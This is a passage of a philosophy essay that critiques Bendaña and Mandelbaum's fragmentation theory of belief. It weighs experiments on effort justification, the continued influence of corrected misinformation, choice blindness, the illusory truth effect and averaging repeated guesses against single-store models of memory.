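2. Anyone who works that hard to join without liking the Marines is an idiot.
3. I am not an idiot.
4. So I must like the Marines.

The argument is valid. If she didn't like the Marines, the first two premises would imply that she was an idiot, which contradicts the third. She could also avoid the contradiction by rejecting the second premise. That premise doesn't seem very plausible, because a sensible person can work hard to join something and then be disappointed by it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum's explanation works only if she keeps both that premise and her good opinion of herself.

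A simpler inference might also explain this. In a footnote to *The Science of Belief*, Porot and Mandelbaum describe effort as a proxy for preference, meaning that the more effort people put into something, the more they infer that they like it. They compare this to people assuming that an expensive pill works better. Someone could reason from "I worked hard for this" to "I must like it" without any beliefs about their own intelligence.

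It therefore matters whether effort justification depends on people thinking well of themselves, because the conclusion doesn't follow without the third premise. Bendaña and Mandelbaum report that people with low self-esteem don't show the normal effect, whether the experimenter lowered their self-esteem or it is a lasting trait, as in depression. However, the titles of the three papers they cite suggest that none was mainly about effort justification. Glass (1964) wrote about self-esteem and aggression, Aronson and Mettee (1968) about self-esteem and dishonest behaviour, and Rhodewalt and Agustsdottir (1986) about how people present themselves. These papers may be good evidence that dissonance in general depends on self-esteem, but that wouldn't show that the effect of a harsh initiation disappears in people who think they are stupid.

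If experimenters can lower self-esteem in one session, that also casts doubt on the claim that core beliefs are almost impossible to revise. The belief could be stored in several copies, and the experimenter may have changed only the one in the fragment for the laboratory. But then a core belief is like the old address, in that changing it everywhere is hard even though changing it in one place is easy.

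Porot and Mandelbaum describe an experiment by Zanna and Cooper that gives better evidence that discomfort plays a part in dissonance. Male students took a pill that contained only powdered milk, then wrote essays against allowing controversial speakers on campus, although most students at the time favoured allowing them. Students who had freely agreed to write the essay tended to move towards the view they had defended. But those of them who had been told that the pill would make them tense changed their minds as rarely as students who had simply been instructed to write. They apparently blamed their unease on the pill, and so had no need to change their opinion.

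This is an ingenious result, but it doesn't show how many copies of a belief there are. The studies behind the argument are also old, and many well-known social psychology findings from those decades have failed to replicate. Large replications would have to confirm both the difference between freely chosen and required essays and the effect of low self-esteem before a theory of how beliefs are stored could rely much on either.

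### Explaining strong self-beliefs without copies

If people do cling to their good opinion of themselves, and it affects decisions of every kind, a single stored belief with many connections could explain both. Bendaña and Mandelbaum object that beliefs about logic would then be even harder to revise, because giving one up would require more changes to other beliefs. But nobody has stored infinitely many beliefs, and if what matters is the number of stored connections, "I am a good person" could easily have more than a rule of logic that most people have never put into words. Bendaña and Mandelbaum also suggest that people would give up modus ponens (the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P then Q") on an expert's advice, but people might agree with the sentence "modus ponens isn't valid" and still go on using the rule.

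Another explanation is the psychological immune system that Porot and Mandelbaum describe in *Belief*, which protects beliefs that are central to a person's self-image. This explains resistance at the moment when someone presents the evidence, which copies don't. It also explains resistance in beliefs that are unlikely to have many copies. Porot and Mandelbaum give the example of an ardent supporter of the psychologist Jordan Peterson who sees sharing his worldview as part of their identity and dismisses evidence that he isn't an expert on nutrition. A recent convert who learned about Peterson on one website in one room might be just as stubborn. The man who moved house, by contrast, has many copies of a belief but gives it up easily. If cases like these are typical, a belief's resistance depends on how much it matters to the person, not on how many copies there are.

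In a footnote, Bendaña and Mandelbaum allow that beliefs about the self may be built into the architecture instead of being stored in every fragment. A pocket calculator carries digits correctly without storing a statement of the rule for carrying them, and a mind could likewise favour conclusions that flatter it without storing "I am good" anywhere. This avoids having to explain how the copies are made. If the belief is stored in every fragment, a tourist who leaves a museum with 40 new fragments also needs 40 new copies of it, and a process that wrote them automatically would already be much like a built-in rule. But a built-in rule shouldn't depend on what people have learned about themselves, so it is hard to see why it would be missing in people with depression, or why an experimenter could switch it off by lowering someone's self-esteem.

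An experiment could help decide between these explanations. Researchers could use false test results to convince people in one room that they aren't very intelligent, and then have them work hard to join a dull discussion group, either in that room or in a different one. If core beliefs have separate copies, effort justification should disappear in the first room but survive in the second. If there is one belief with many connections, effort justification should disappear in both rooms. If there is a built-in rule, it should survive in both. The psychological immune system explanation doesn't predict anything specific about rooms, but it does imply that most people should reject the test results.

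## Do people really store contradictory beliefs?

Extra copies of a belief would cause no trouble if they always agreed. But Bendaña and Mandelbaum think people also store many pairs of beliefs that contradict each other. Their evidence comes from experiments on reading false statements, on news reports that are later corrected, on survey answers that an experimenter secretly alters, and on false claims that people encounter more than once.

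In all these experiments, people respond as if a claim were true when they seem to know it is false. That can happen without contradictory beliefs. Suppose a friend tells you that a restaurant has closed down, then realises it was a different restaurant. That evening someone suggests eating there, and you reply that it has closed. You may have stored both the belief that it has closed and the belief that it hasn't. Or you may believe only that it is open, but have remembered your friend's first remark and failed to use the correction. Or you may have wanted to stay at home and made up a reason on the spot. Fragmentation predicts that people often store contradictory beliefs, so the experiments support it only if they rule out the other two explanations.

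### Believing whatever you read

Mandelbaum defends the Spinozan theory, which holds that people automatically believe every statement they understand and can reject it only afterwards, with effort. On this theory, someone who reads that clouds are made of cotton candy believes it, if only for a moment. Most people assume instead that they can understand a statement first and then decide whether to believe it, which psychologists call the Cartesian theory, after Descartes.

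Bongiorno (2021), in *Spinozan Doxasticism About Delusions*, explains how experimenters can test the competing theories by distracting people. If accepting and rejecting a statement result from the same effortful process, distraction should interfere with both. If only rejection takes effort, distracted people should keep believing statements they would otherwise have rejected.

In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) had people read made-up definitions of Hopi words, such as "a twyrin is a doctor", and told them shortly after each one whether it was true or false. On some trials, people also had to respond to a tone while they took in this feedback. The interruption made them more likely to remember false definitions as true, but not more likely to remember true ones as false.

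This is what the Spinozan theory predicts, but a habit of guessing would produce the same pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people remember the feedback for 60 per cent of the definitions and guess "true" for the rest. They will be right about all the true definitions and 60 per cent of the false ones. If the interruption reduces their memory to 40 per cent, their score will fall to 40 per cent on the false definitions and stay the same on the true ones. The interruption seems to affect only the false definitions, although it has reduced memory for both kinds of feedback equally.

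In later experiments, reported in *You can't not believe everything you read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) had people read reports about a criminal defendant, which included details labelled as false, and then recommend a prison sentence. Porot and Mandelbaum report that distracted readers recommended longer sentences when the false details were incriminating and shorter ones when they favoured the defendant. In a third experiment, people who had to read quickly made the same kind of mistake when judging how much they liked a college student.

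These results are harder to explain as guessing, because people used the false details to reach a further conclusion. But the results don't show that anyone held contradictory beliefs. A distracted reader who didn't take in the label "false" would have had a mistaken belief about the crime, but no belief that contradicted it. To establish a contradiction, the experimenters would have needed to show that the same reader also believed the detail was false.

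Bendaña and Mandelbaum give another argument that credulity leads to contradictory beliefs. They say people constantly encounter conflicting statements and are often too distracted to reject the false ones, so they must end up believing many statements that contradict each other. The argument is reasonable if the Spinozan theory is true, but they acknowledge that the theory is controversial. Bongiorno reports that Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2019) ran experiments similar to Gilbert's and got very different results, and that Street and Kingstone (2016) also dispute the evidence.

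The argument may not need such a strong theory. In *The Science of Belief*, Porot and Mandelbaum point out that everyday psychology already includes a modest version of the idea, that people tend to believe what they hear. Ruth believed her colleague about the swimming pool and later believed a leaflet that said the opposite. Both sources seemed reliable, so she could have believed each one after careful thought. Fragmentation requires the first belief to survive the second, and experiments on how people take in a single statement can't test whether it does.

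The Spinozan theory also fits awkwardly with the claim that the mind automatically resolves contradictions within a fragment. If someone at a desk reads a statement that conflicts with what they learned there, Fragmentation predicts that the conflict will trigger revision automatically. On the Spinozan theory, rejecting the statement takes attention, and distracted people often fail to do it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum could say that the mind detects the conflict automatically but needs effort to resolve it. In that case, distracted people will often have contradictions within a single fragment, so finding a contradiction won't show that the beliefs are in separate fragments.

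### The warehouse fire

Someone who remembers a correction but still uses the claim it corrected is a better candidate for having contradictory beliefs. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, gave 64 undergraduates a booklet of 13 short messages about a warehouse fire, one to a page. For two of the three groups, the fifth message said that a closet contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. One of these groups read on the next page that the closet had been empty, and the other read this correction in the twelfth message. The control group read from the start that the closet was empty.

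The students then wrote down what they remembered, did an unrelated task for ten minutes, and answered questions about the fire. Ten of the questions required an inference, such as what could have caused the explosions. Johnson and Seifert counted the answers that made sense only if someone had carelessly stored dangerous materials, as well as direct references to the paint and cylinders.

| Group | Average number of answers implying carelessly stored materials | Average number of references to paint or cylinders | Students who recalled the correction |
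|---|---|---|---|
| Correction on the next page | 4.0 | 3.5 | 90.9% |
| Correction near the end | 3.5 | 2.7 | 100% |
| No mention of paint or cylinders | 1.3 | 1.0 | n/a |

The pattern stayed the same without the few students who didn't recall the correction. Bendaña and Mandelbaum, relying on Johnson and Seifert's longer 1994 article, report that 90 per cent of the students who read a correction still referred to the dangerous materials, and give a higher average of 4.9 inferences out of ten. One person, asked what might have caused the toxic fumes, answered "Burning paint." Psychologists call this reliance on corrected information the continued influence effect.

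The effect is real, but probably smaller than the original experiment suggested. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four possible answers, one of which blamed the paint and cylinders. Those who had read the false claim and its correction gave that answer an average of 21.7 points out of 60, against 15.8 for those who had never read the claim. Dividing the points evenly would have given it 15. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half of the 1.52 in the original, and with so few participants the true figure could be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.29.

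Corrections also help somewhat. In *Comparing the use of open and closed questions*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) had 78 Americans read the story online. Those who read a correction blamed the paint and cylinders significantly less often than those who didn't.

The control group shows that people construct some of these answers on the spot. Nobody had told these students about paint or gas cylinders, yet they gave about a third as many answers implying careless storage as the other students. Asking people what caused an explosion prompts them to think of something explosive. But construction can't explain the remaining two thirds, which depended on having read the false claim.

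The remaining possibilities are that people store two contradictory beliefs or that they store the correction but don't use it. Johnson and Seifert favour something close to the latter. Students who read the correction late did about as badly as those who read it earlier, even though they had more time to draw conclusions from the false claim. This suggests that the trouble didn't lie in tracking down conclusions they had already drawn. Johnson and Seifert concluded that people can retrieve a discredited claim after the correction and use it to draw new conclusions. Perhaps they do this because the claim supplies a cause that the story otherwise lacks, or because merely mentioning the paint and cylinders makes them easier to think of.

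A follow-up by Johnson and Seifert (1994) supports the first suggestion. People used a discredited claim in their inferences when it explained something in the story, but not when the story mentioned the same material only in passing. They also found that a correction worked better when it included a replacement cause, although Connor Desai and Reimers found no clear advantage when they added that the fire was arson.

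If the students believed both that the closet was empty and that it contained gas cylinders, it isn't obvious why an alternative cause would help. If they instead remembered the false claim and used it because they needed an explanation, a better explanation should make them less likely to use it. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reported a result that also fits this account: people relied less on retracted information if the experimenters had explained the effect to them beforehand. The warning could have made people more careful to check for a correction before answering, though Mandelbaum could equally say that it made them put more effort into rejecting the false claim.

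Some students may also have remembered the correction without believing it. A student who thought that the police were covering for the warehouse's owner would have only one belief about the closet, the false one, even while remembering the message that it was empty.

### Does using a claim mean believing it?

The students used both the false claim and the correction in their answers, and Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude from this that the students held contradictory beliefs. They explicitly assume that relying on a piece of information in non-hypothetical inference is enough to make it a belief. "Non-hypothetical" excludes cases in which someone only supposes that something is true to see what would follow.

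If we accept the assumption, there is almost no difference between holding two contradictory beliefs and failing to use a correction. A student might remember the gas cylinders, forget the correction for a moment and infer that the cylinders exploded. The student has then used the claim about the cylinders in inference, and so believes it, despite having believed the correction when answering another question. On this view, the student has contradictory beliefs, though most psychologists would describe this as a lapse of memory.

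But the inferences in this experiment may have been hypothetical. The fire was fictional, and Johnson and Seifert told the students to answer according to their understanding of the reports. Someone who explains why Ophelia drowned makes inferences about Hamlet and Polonius without believing that either existed. The students may have been doing the same with the warehouse, in which case their answers show how they understood a story, not what they believed about the world. Experiments with real news headlines avoid this problem.

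We could also reject the assumption. The claim about the cylinders played only part of the role beliefs usually play. It affected the students' answers about what caused the fire, but when Johnson and Seifert asked directly about corrections, nearly all the students recalled that someone had withdrawn it. A firefighter who believed that there were gas cylinders in a closet would also keep away from it, warn colleagues and object if anyone called it empty. If believing something requires this wider pattern of behavior, the students had one belief and a misleading memory.

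Bendaña and Mandelbaum could fall back on their offer to replace the word "belief" with "information". That makes their conclusion very easy to defend, because people obviously store contradictory information, such as when they remember both what a liar told them and what really happened. But it also removes the conflict with the Web, which rules out contradictory beliefs but allows people to remember lies. The experiments are evidence against the Web only if they show that people believe the false claim, and showing that depends on the assumption about inference.

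Bendaña and Mandelbaum's other example of a belief outlasting the evidence against it comes from a 1992 experiment by Anderson and Kellam. People thought about how firefighting might be connected with willingness to take risks, and so came to believe that it was. They then saw a graph that contradicted this belief and, according to Bendaña and Mandelbaum, understood and accepted what the graph showed. When asked about firefighters and risk in general, they answered according to the graph, but they judged particular cases by their earlier belief.

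These people had at least accepted the correction, but their two answers may not have contradicted each other. Someone can believe that cautious people generally make better firefighters and still expect a particular daredevil to be good at the job. And a person who reads about one firefighter may judge the case by how well it fits a familiar picture, without thinking of the graph.

### Defending an answer you didn't give

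Bendaña and Mandelbaum also discuss choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has switched their choice. In the original version, by Johansson and colleagues (2005), people picked the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter hid both faces, then showed them one, sometimes the one they hadn't picked, and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't detect the switch and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

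Hall and colleagues (2012) did something similar with moral and political opinions in Sweden. In Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account, some participants agreed that it can be morally permissible to do something that might harm innocent people. When the researchers later changed "permissible" to "forbidden" on their survey, some participants didn't notice and explained why they agreed with the new statement. The switch also affected their later decisions.

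Hall and colleagues were reluctant to conclude that half of all Swedes have no articulated attitudes on the most visible moral issues of the day. If people had no lasting attitudes, it would also be hard to explain why they usually give similar answers from one survey to the next. Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose that these people hold both attitudes, and that different stimuli bring out different ones.

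It is difficult to believe that participants store contradictory beliefs about the faces. A participant who has just picked the face on the left has no obvious reason to have stored the belief that the one on the right is more attractive. It is much more likely that the participant trusts the experimenter, looks at the face on the card and finds something nice to say about it. Constructing that answer requires only one false belief, "this is the face I chose".

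Contradictory stored beliefs are more plausible for the moral opinions, since many people have at some time agreed with each side of an argument. But people could instead have stored several considerations that don't contradict one another, such as that it is terrible to hurt innocent people and that a surgeon sometimes has to risk a patient's life to save it. People would then think of the surgeon when they see "permissible" next to their own tick, and of the victims when they see "forbidden". They would still answer most surveys consistently, because the same question tends to bring the same considerations to mind.

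An experimenter could test for the two beliefs before making the switch. If participants already hold both, some should agree with "permissible" in one setting and "forbidden" in another, and those people should be the ones who later fail to notice the switch. If participants construct their answers, the people who fail to notice should mostly be those who haven't thought much about the question. Bendaña and Mandelbaum report no such test, and until someone runs one, a constructed answer is the simpler explanation. The effect on later decisions doesn't change this, because people can remember and act on a reason they made up an hour earlier.

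### Saris and kilts

People are more likely to think a statement is true if they have encountered it before. In this illusory truth effect, repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite an experiment by Fazio and colleagues (2015) in which the effect occurred even for statements that people knew to be false. Reading that "a sari is the name of the short pleated skirt worn by Scots" made people rate that statement as more likely to be true, even if they could correctly name the skirt.

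Bendaña and Mandelbaum report that after one repetition, people taking a simple true-or-false test answered "true" to about half of the statements they knew were false. They don't give the rate without repetition, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the error the repetition caused. Porot and Mandelbaum list later experiments in which repetition also made people more likely to accept fake news and conspiracy theories, and raised truth ratings for the claim that the Earth is a perfect square. They think the simplest explanation is that mere exposure to a statement causes people to believe it.

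Repetition may create beliefs in many cases. If someone has never heard of a politician and keeps reading that she once worked in a bank, they will probably come to believe it. But when people know that the skirt is called a kilt, the evidence that they also store a contradictory belief is weak. A rating that rises from "certainly false" to "probably false" doesn't show that anyone believes the statement. More importantly, people gave the correct answer when they had to name the skirt themselves. If they had also stored the belief that it is called a sari, we would expect some of them to say "sari".

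Bendaña and Mandelbaum count a claim as a belief if people rely on it in inference, and people can rate a sentence as true without doing that. A better test would be to repeat the sentence about saris and then ask people to choose an outfit for a guest at a Highland wedding. If they choose a sari, they are using the false claim as a premise.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum mention that people also rate a sentence as truer when it appears in a font that is easy to read. People's stored beliefs about Scottish dress don't depend on the font of a question, so at least part of the rating must reflect how easily they read the sentence at that moment. Repetition probably works in much the same way, with people ticking "true" because the sentence sounds familiar, without using what they know.

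### Contradictions in the same room

Even if the students in the warehouse experiment did hold contradictory beliefs, Fragmentation does not easily explain how. They read the false claim and its correction minutes apart, in the same booklet and the same room. By the Environmental Principle, both should have gone into the fragment for that room, where the mind is supposed to remove contradictions automatically. The students who read the correction on the very next page should have relied on the false claim least, but they relied on it at least as much as the others.

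Bendaña and Mandelbaum offer two possible explanations. One is that the context changed as time passed between the messages, so the correction went into a new fragment. If so, a longer gap should make a new fragment more likely, and more students should keep the false claim when the correction comes near the end. Johnson and Seifert's experiment happened to test this by comparing students who read the correction near the end with students who read it right away. Those who read it near the end gave slightly fewer answers implying careless storage, but the difference was not significant.

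Bendaña and Mandelbaum could reply that turning a page already opens a new fragment, so a longer gap makes no difference. But then each of the 13 messages would have its own fragment, and it would be hard to explain how anyone followed the story. Contradictory beliefs would also hardly ever end up in the same fragment, so the automatic removal of contradictions would rarely happen.

Researchers have independent ways of checking where one episode ends and another begins in memory. In *Event boundaries structure the contents of long-term memory*, Davis and Campbell (2022) report that young adults associate things within one event more strongly than things on either side of a boundary, such as a jump in time in a story. An experimenter can therefore put a boundary between a false claim and its correction and measure the effect.

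Sanderson, Farrell and Ecker (2022), in *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect*, used changes of place as boundaries. In their first experiment, the boundary made no difference. In the second, people relied on the false claim less when there was a boundary.

Fragmentation could explain why a boundary would help. The correction would be in a separate fragment, and if that fragment were still open when the questions came, people would find the correction and not the false claim. But the theory can't easily explain why people did worse without a boundary, because both messages should then have been in one fragment and the false claim should have been gone before anyone asked about it. Sanderson and colleagues think the second result fits better with the idea that people sometimes fail to retrieve the correction and that a boundary makes retrieving it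 easier. Two experiments with different outcomes aren't conclusive. Perhaps these boundaries were too slight to open a new fragment, though it would be odd if turning a page could open one and a change of place couldn't.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum's other explanation is that the students put the false claim into a fragment about the causes of the fire, and put the correction somewhere else because it didn't offer a cause. This fits some of the evidence well, such as the finding that a false claim persists when it explains something but not when it is a passing detail in the story. It also explains why offering another cause might help correct the false claim, since news of arson would go into the fragment about causes and conflict with the false claim there.

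But the two messages were about the same thing, since the first described what was in a closet and the second reported that the closet was empty. If the first belongs under "causes of the fire", the second seems to belong there too, because it denies that the supposed cause existed. The theory also allows headings other than places only for concepts that matter to the person, and a fictional fire can't have mattered much to students who were taking part for course credit.

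The web experiments by Connor Desai and Reimers make both replies harder to defend. As Laurent and colleagues describe them, two of these experiments included people who never read the false claim as a separate message. They read only the correction, which said that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas cylinders had been empty. These people blamed the paint and cylinders just as often as people who had read the claim first. The correction may have worked perfectly for everyone, with both groups only guessing, in which case no contradiction survived. Or a sentence denying the claim may be enough to make people use it. If so, neither the passage of time nor a special heading could have put the claim and its denial into different fragments, because they arrived in a single sentence.

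Bendaña and Mandelbaum also say that people who read a retraction while distracted should store it in a new fragment. In their example of learning about warblers at Bar Bert, however, they say that distraction keeps information in the fragment where it first went. They may have different processes in mind, but they don't explain why distraction would create a new fragment for a retraction and prevent one for a fact about birds.

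The idea of a special heading is still testable, because opening a fragment is supposed to make everything in it available. An experimenter could print an irrelevant detail beside each message, such as a street name beside the false claim and a dog's name beside the correction. If the false claim is in a fragment about causes, asking what caused the explosions should also help people remember the street name. Asking about the correction should help them remember the dog's name. If people simply retrieved one message and missed the other, there is less reason to expect them to remember the detail beside the one they retrieved.

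An experiment in two rooms would avoid the difficulty. People would read the false claim in one room and the correction in the other, and answer questions about the fire in both. They would count as using the claim non-hypothetically only if they thought it was about a real event and had something to lose by getting it wrong, such as money staked on their answers. Fragmentation predicts that they would bet on the gas cylinders in the first room and on the empty closet in the second.

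## Could a single memory with context-sensitive recall explain the same results?

Even if people in the two-room experiment did bet on the gas cylinders in the first room and on the empty closet in the second, they might have a single memory containing both messages rather than two separate stores. Each room might simply remind them of the message they read there. This kind of explanation could also account for much of the evidence that Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite.

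### Octopuses and spiders

Norby develops the objection with the example of a man called Magellan, who believes that Apple Street runs north–south, that Banana Street runs east–west, and that the two streets are parallel. Magellan has never had all three beliefs in mind at once. A defender of fragmentation will say that the third belief is in a different fragment from the other two, and Norby asks what this fragment could be in psychological terms.

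Psychologists do divide memory into separate systems. For instance, there is good evidence that knowledge about animals depends on a different system from knowledge about tools. But these divisions don't separate the beliefs involved in most contradictions. A woman might believe that octopuses have eight legs, that they aren't arachnids, and that every creature with eight legs is an arachnid. A picture of an octopus might remind her of the first two beliefs but not the third. All three are about animals, so they should be in the same system, yet she can overlook the contradiction just as Magellan does.

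Norby's explanation is that memories in the same store have different cues. How easily a person recalls one depends on how recently they last retrieved it, how often they have rehearsed it, and whether something around them reminds them of it. You might be unable to name the capital of Oregon until someone gives you the first three letters, "Sal". The letters help you recall "Salem", but not necessarily anything else from the same geography lesson.

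Many models of memory link related beliefs in a network, so that thinking of one makes others easier to recall. Norby doesn't think these networks contain fragments either, because two beliefs can share some cues and not others, and links can be temporary or work in only one direction. A belief about octopuses might be linked to beliefs about squid, aquariums and a restaurant in Lisbon, and each of those has links of its own, with no boundary between one group of beliefs and the next.

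Bendaña and Mandelbaum are agnostic about whether concepts, unlike beliefs, sit in a single central store that every context can reach. If there is such a store, seeing an octopus would activate the same concept in any room, and it would be odd if that never helped people find their beliefs about octopuses.

### What does "active" mean?

Explaining behaviour by fragments requires a rule that connects beliefs with behaviour. The obvious rule is that you are disposed to act as if a belief is true when the fragment containing it is active. Norby objects that a fragment being active just means that its beliefs guide what you do, so the rule amounts to saying that you are disposed to act as if something is true when you are disposed to act as if it is true.

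We can avoid this by specifying when a fragment becomes active without mentioning the behaviour we want to explain. But Norby argues that we then no longer need fragments. If we know that Ruth's kitchen reminds her of the leaflet and her office reminds her of what her colleague said, we can predict her answers about the swimming pool without dividing her beliefs into fragments.

A weaker rule is that people act on their beliefs in some circumstances. Norby thinks this fails to distinguish belief from merely going along with something. Suppose a friend tells you that the man with the gold tooth stole her hat. You know the tooth isn't gold, but you talk as if it were, to keep the conversation moving. So in some circumstances you act as if the tooth is gold without believing that it is.

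This last point is less of a problem for Bendaña and Mandelbaum, who count a claim as a belief if people rely on it in non-hypothetical inference. They can say you were only supposing that the tooth was gold. You would also stop supposing it when the conversation ended, whereas a fragment can open again next week.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum also have a partial answer to the charge of triviality. Norby was writing about philosophers such as Lewis, Stalnaker and Egan, who don't propose detailed rules for when a fragment opens. Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose rules based on places, headings and how recently a fragment was open, so their theory makes predictions that could be false. But a critic could restate some of these rules without fragments, for example by saying that a belief comes to mind more easily in the place where the person learned it.

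The claim that beliefs become available in groups is harder for a critic to restate in terms of a single memory. A list of when each light in a house goes out doesn't explain why the kitchen lights always go out together. A shared circuit explains this, and it also lets us predict that a new light on that circuit will go out with the others. Similarly, if Ruth has learned ten unrelated facts at the office and stored them in one fragment, a reminder that opens the fragment should make all ten available, and the same should be true of any facts she adds to it later. If each fact has its own cues, we have no reason to expect this.

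Michael Murez's *Belief Fragments and Mental Files* raises a related dilemma, that fragments and mental files threaten to be "either explanatorily lightweight or empirically refuted". Murez tries to answer it, but Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory is vulnerable to both objections. If a fragment belongs to a room and is retrieved as a whole, going back to the room should restore the memory, but in the doorway experiment it didn't. If moods, moments and topics can also be headings, the theory fits the experiments better, but then almost any beliefs that someone uses together could count as a fragment.

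Philosophers disagree about mental files for similar reasons. Goodman and Gray (2022) argue that a person can rationally treat several thoughts as being about the same thing without having a mental file for it. Clarke replies in *Mental Filing Systems* that their revision of the theory is misguided.

### Two guesses from one person

The average of many people's guesses is often more accurate than any one person's guess. Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite an experiment by Vul and Pashler (2008) that found a similar effect within individuals. People answered questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. One group answered the same questions again immediately, and the other three weeks later. The experimenters didn't warn people about the second round, and asked them not to repeat their first answers.

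Second guesses tended to be worse than first guesses, so people weren't simply looking up better information. But the average of the two was more accurate than either one, and the benefit was larger after three weeks. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) repeated the study with a preregistered plan and also concluded that averaging one person's two guesses improves accuracy, according to a McGraw Hill statistics exercise that quotes them.

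To see why averaging helps, suppose that each guess has two sources of error. One is a bias, b, which is the same both times. The other is a random error with variance s². Let r be the correlation between the two random errors, so that r is 1 if the second error repeats the first and 0 if they are unrelated. Then:

expected squared error of one guess = b² + s²

expected squared error of the average = b² + s²(1 + r)/2

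If b is 5 and s is 10, the results are:

| Answer | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| One guess | 125 |
| Average of two guesses, r = 1 | 125 |
| Average of two guesses, r = 0.6 | 105 |
| Average of two guesses, r = 0.2 | 85 |
| Average of two guesses, r = 0 | 75 |

Averaging reduces only the random part of the error. The bias contributes 25 in every row, however many times the person guesses.

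The calculation assumes that both guesses are equally good. If the second has a larger random error, with s equal to 12 instead of 10, averaging helps less. With r at 0.6, the average has an expected squared error of 122, compared with 125 for the first guess and 169 for the second. With r at 0.7, the average's error rises to 128, so the person would do better keeping the first guess. Bendaña and Mandelbaum are therefore right that the errors must be fairly independent for averaging to help.

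Bendaña and Mandelbaum think this is a problem for the Web. If people use everything they know when they first answer, a second guess can only add noise. In the example, if the second guess were the first plus enough unrelated noise to raise its expected squared error to 169, the average of the two would have an expected squared error of 136, which is higher than the first guess's. They suggest that people draw each guess from a different fragment, and that after three weeks the second guess is more likely to come from an unrelated one.

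But people could produce the same result with a single store if they don't consult all of it each time. Someone might first think about how large the United States is and how many small airfields it has, and later about how many other countries there are. Suppose 20 of the 100 units of random variance come from false impressions that last for weeks, 40 from whatever is on the person's mind that day, and 40 from which facts occur to them at that moment. Two guesses on the same day share the first two sources of error, so r is 0.6. Guesses three weeks apart share only the first, so r is 0.2. Averaging therefore helps more after the delay, even though the person has only one store.

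The accuracy of averaged guesses doesn't depend on any particular theory of storage. Nash (2017), in *Sequential sampling magnitude estimation and the wisdom of crowds*, says that averages of many people's guesses and of one person's repeated guesses are often accurate "for reasons of probability".

The group that guessed again immediately is also hard for Fragmentation to explain. These people hadn't changed rooms, so the fragment they had just used should still have been open. If their second guesses had partly independent errors, they were probably drawing on different beliefs from the same fragment. Sampling within one fragment could also explain the results after three weeks. The instruction not to repeat an answer may have sent people to another fragment, but under the search procedure, people look elsewhere only when the open fragment doesn't contain an answer.

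The experiment is therefore evidence against the Web only if the Web requires people to use all their beliefs every time they answer a question. It doesn't show that people have more than one store.

In another footnote, Bendaña and Mandelbaum even count a random-sampling model of memory, by Ecker and colleagues (2011), as an instance of Fragmentation, because it assumes redundant copies, inconsistent information and no global updating. They don't mention Isolation. A single memory that stored many records and retrieved them at random, one at a time, could have all three features without grouping the records. If such a memory counts as fragmented, Norby has little reason to object to Fragmentation, but the theory no longer predicts which beliefs should come to mind together.

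### Memories that carry their context

Psychologists have developed detailed models of how recall from a single memory could depend on context. In the temporal context model, a person's current mental context is a blend of recent experiences, weighted toward the latest. Whatever the person learns becomes linked to the context at that moment. Recalling it later partly restores that context, which makes other things learned in similar contexts easier to recall.

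In *Human memory reconsolidation can be explained using the temporal context model* (2011), Sederberg and colleagues apply the model to Hupbach's experiment. When people in that experiment had a reminder, they mixed objects from the second set into the first but not the reverse. Bendaña and Mandelbaum claim in a footnote that the Web can't explain this, because a single store that is constantly updated as a whole should make mistakes equally likely in both directions.

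A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how the asymmetry can arise:

| Objects | Link to the first session's context | Link to the second session's context |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 1.0 | 0 |
| Second set, without a reminder | 0 | 1.0 |
| Second set, after a reminder | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The reminder restores part of the first session's context, so the objects that people learn next become linked to both sessions. When people later try to recall the first set, they think back to the first session, and some objects from the second set come to mind as well. When they try to recall the second set, they think back to the second session, which has no link to the first set because it hadn't happened yet when they learned that set. So people mistakenly include objects from the second set when recalling the first, but not the reverse. Without a reminder, they make few mistakes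 either way.

This simplified version works only if people trying to recall the second set think of what was distinctive about that session. If they also thought of the reminder, it would bring back objects from the first set. The simplified version also doesn't explain why the room is a better reminder than, say, the experimenter. But it needs only one record of each object, whereas Bendaña and Mandelbaum seem to need the second set to be in two fragments. Kenneth Norman, whose laboratory they praise for producing "parade examples" of models like theirs, co-wrote the 2011 paper.

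*Parameters of Memory Reconsolidation* describes an experiment that gives some support to this kind of explanation. People in a brain scanner learned a list of objects interspersed with pictures of mountains, forests and oceans. Days later they returned to the same scanner, where the researchers reactivated their memory of the first list and then taught them a second list without these pictures. When people's brain activity just before a new object resembled the activity that had accompanied the first list, they were more likely to misremember that object as belonging to the first list.

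So the chance of a mistake varied from one object to the next, although people were in the same place throughout the session. If a fragment for the scanner had been open the whole time, all the new objects should have gone into it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum allow that fragments might open and close within seconds. But if a fragment can close while the person is lying still in a scanner, staying in the same place doesn't keep it open.

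The behavioural effect is not fully established. *Intrusions in episodic memory* reports that replicating the high rate of mistakes "was not straightforward". In Kiley and Parks's experiments, a change of mood had no reliable effect on how many correct words people recalled, which is as hard to explain with a context model that includes mood as with fragments that have moods as headings.

Kiley and Parks describe a clearer case in which a change of state affects recall. Gisquet-Verrier and colleagues reminded rats of something they had learned and gave them a drug that blocks the production of new proteins. Many researchers think a reactivated memory needs these proteins to survive. Rats later tested without the drug had impaired memory, but rats given the drug again before the test remembered normally. The drug seems to have acted as part of the context, so that the memory survived but was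 hard to recall without the drug.

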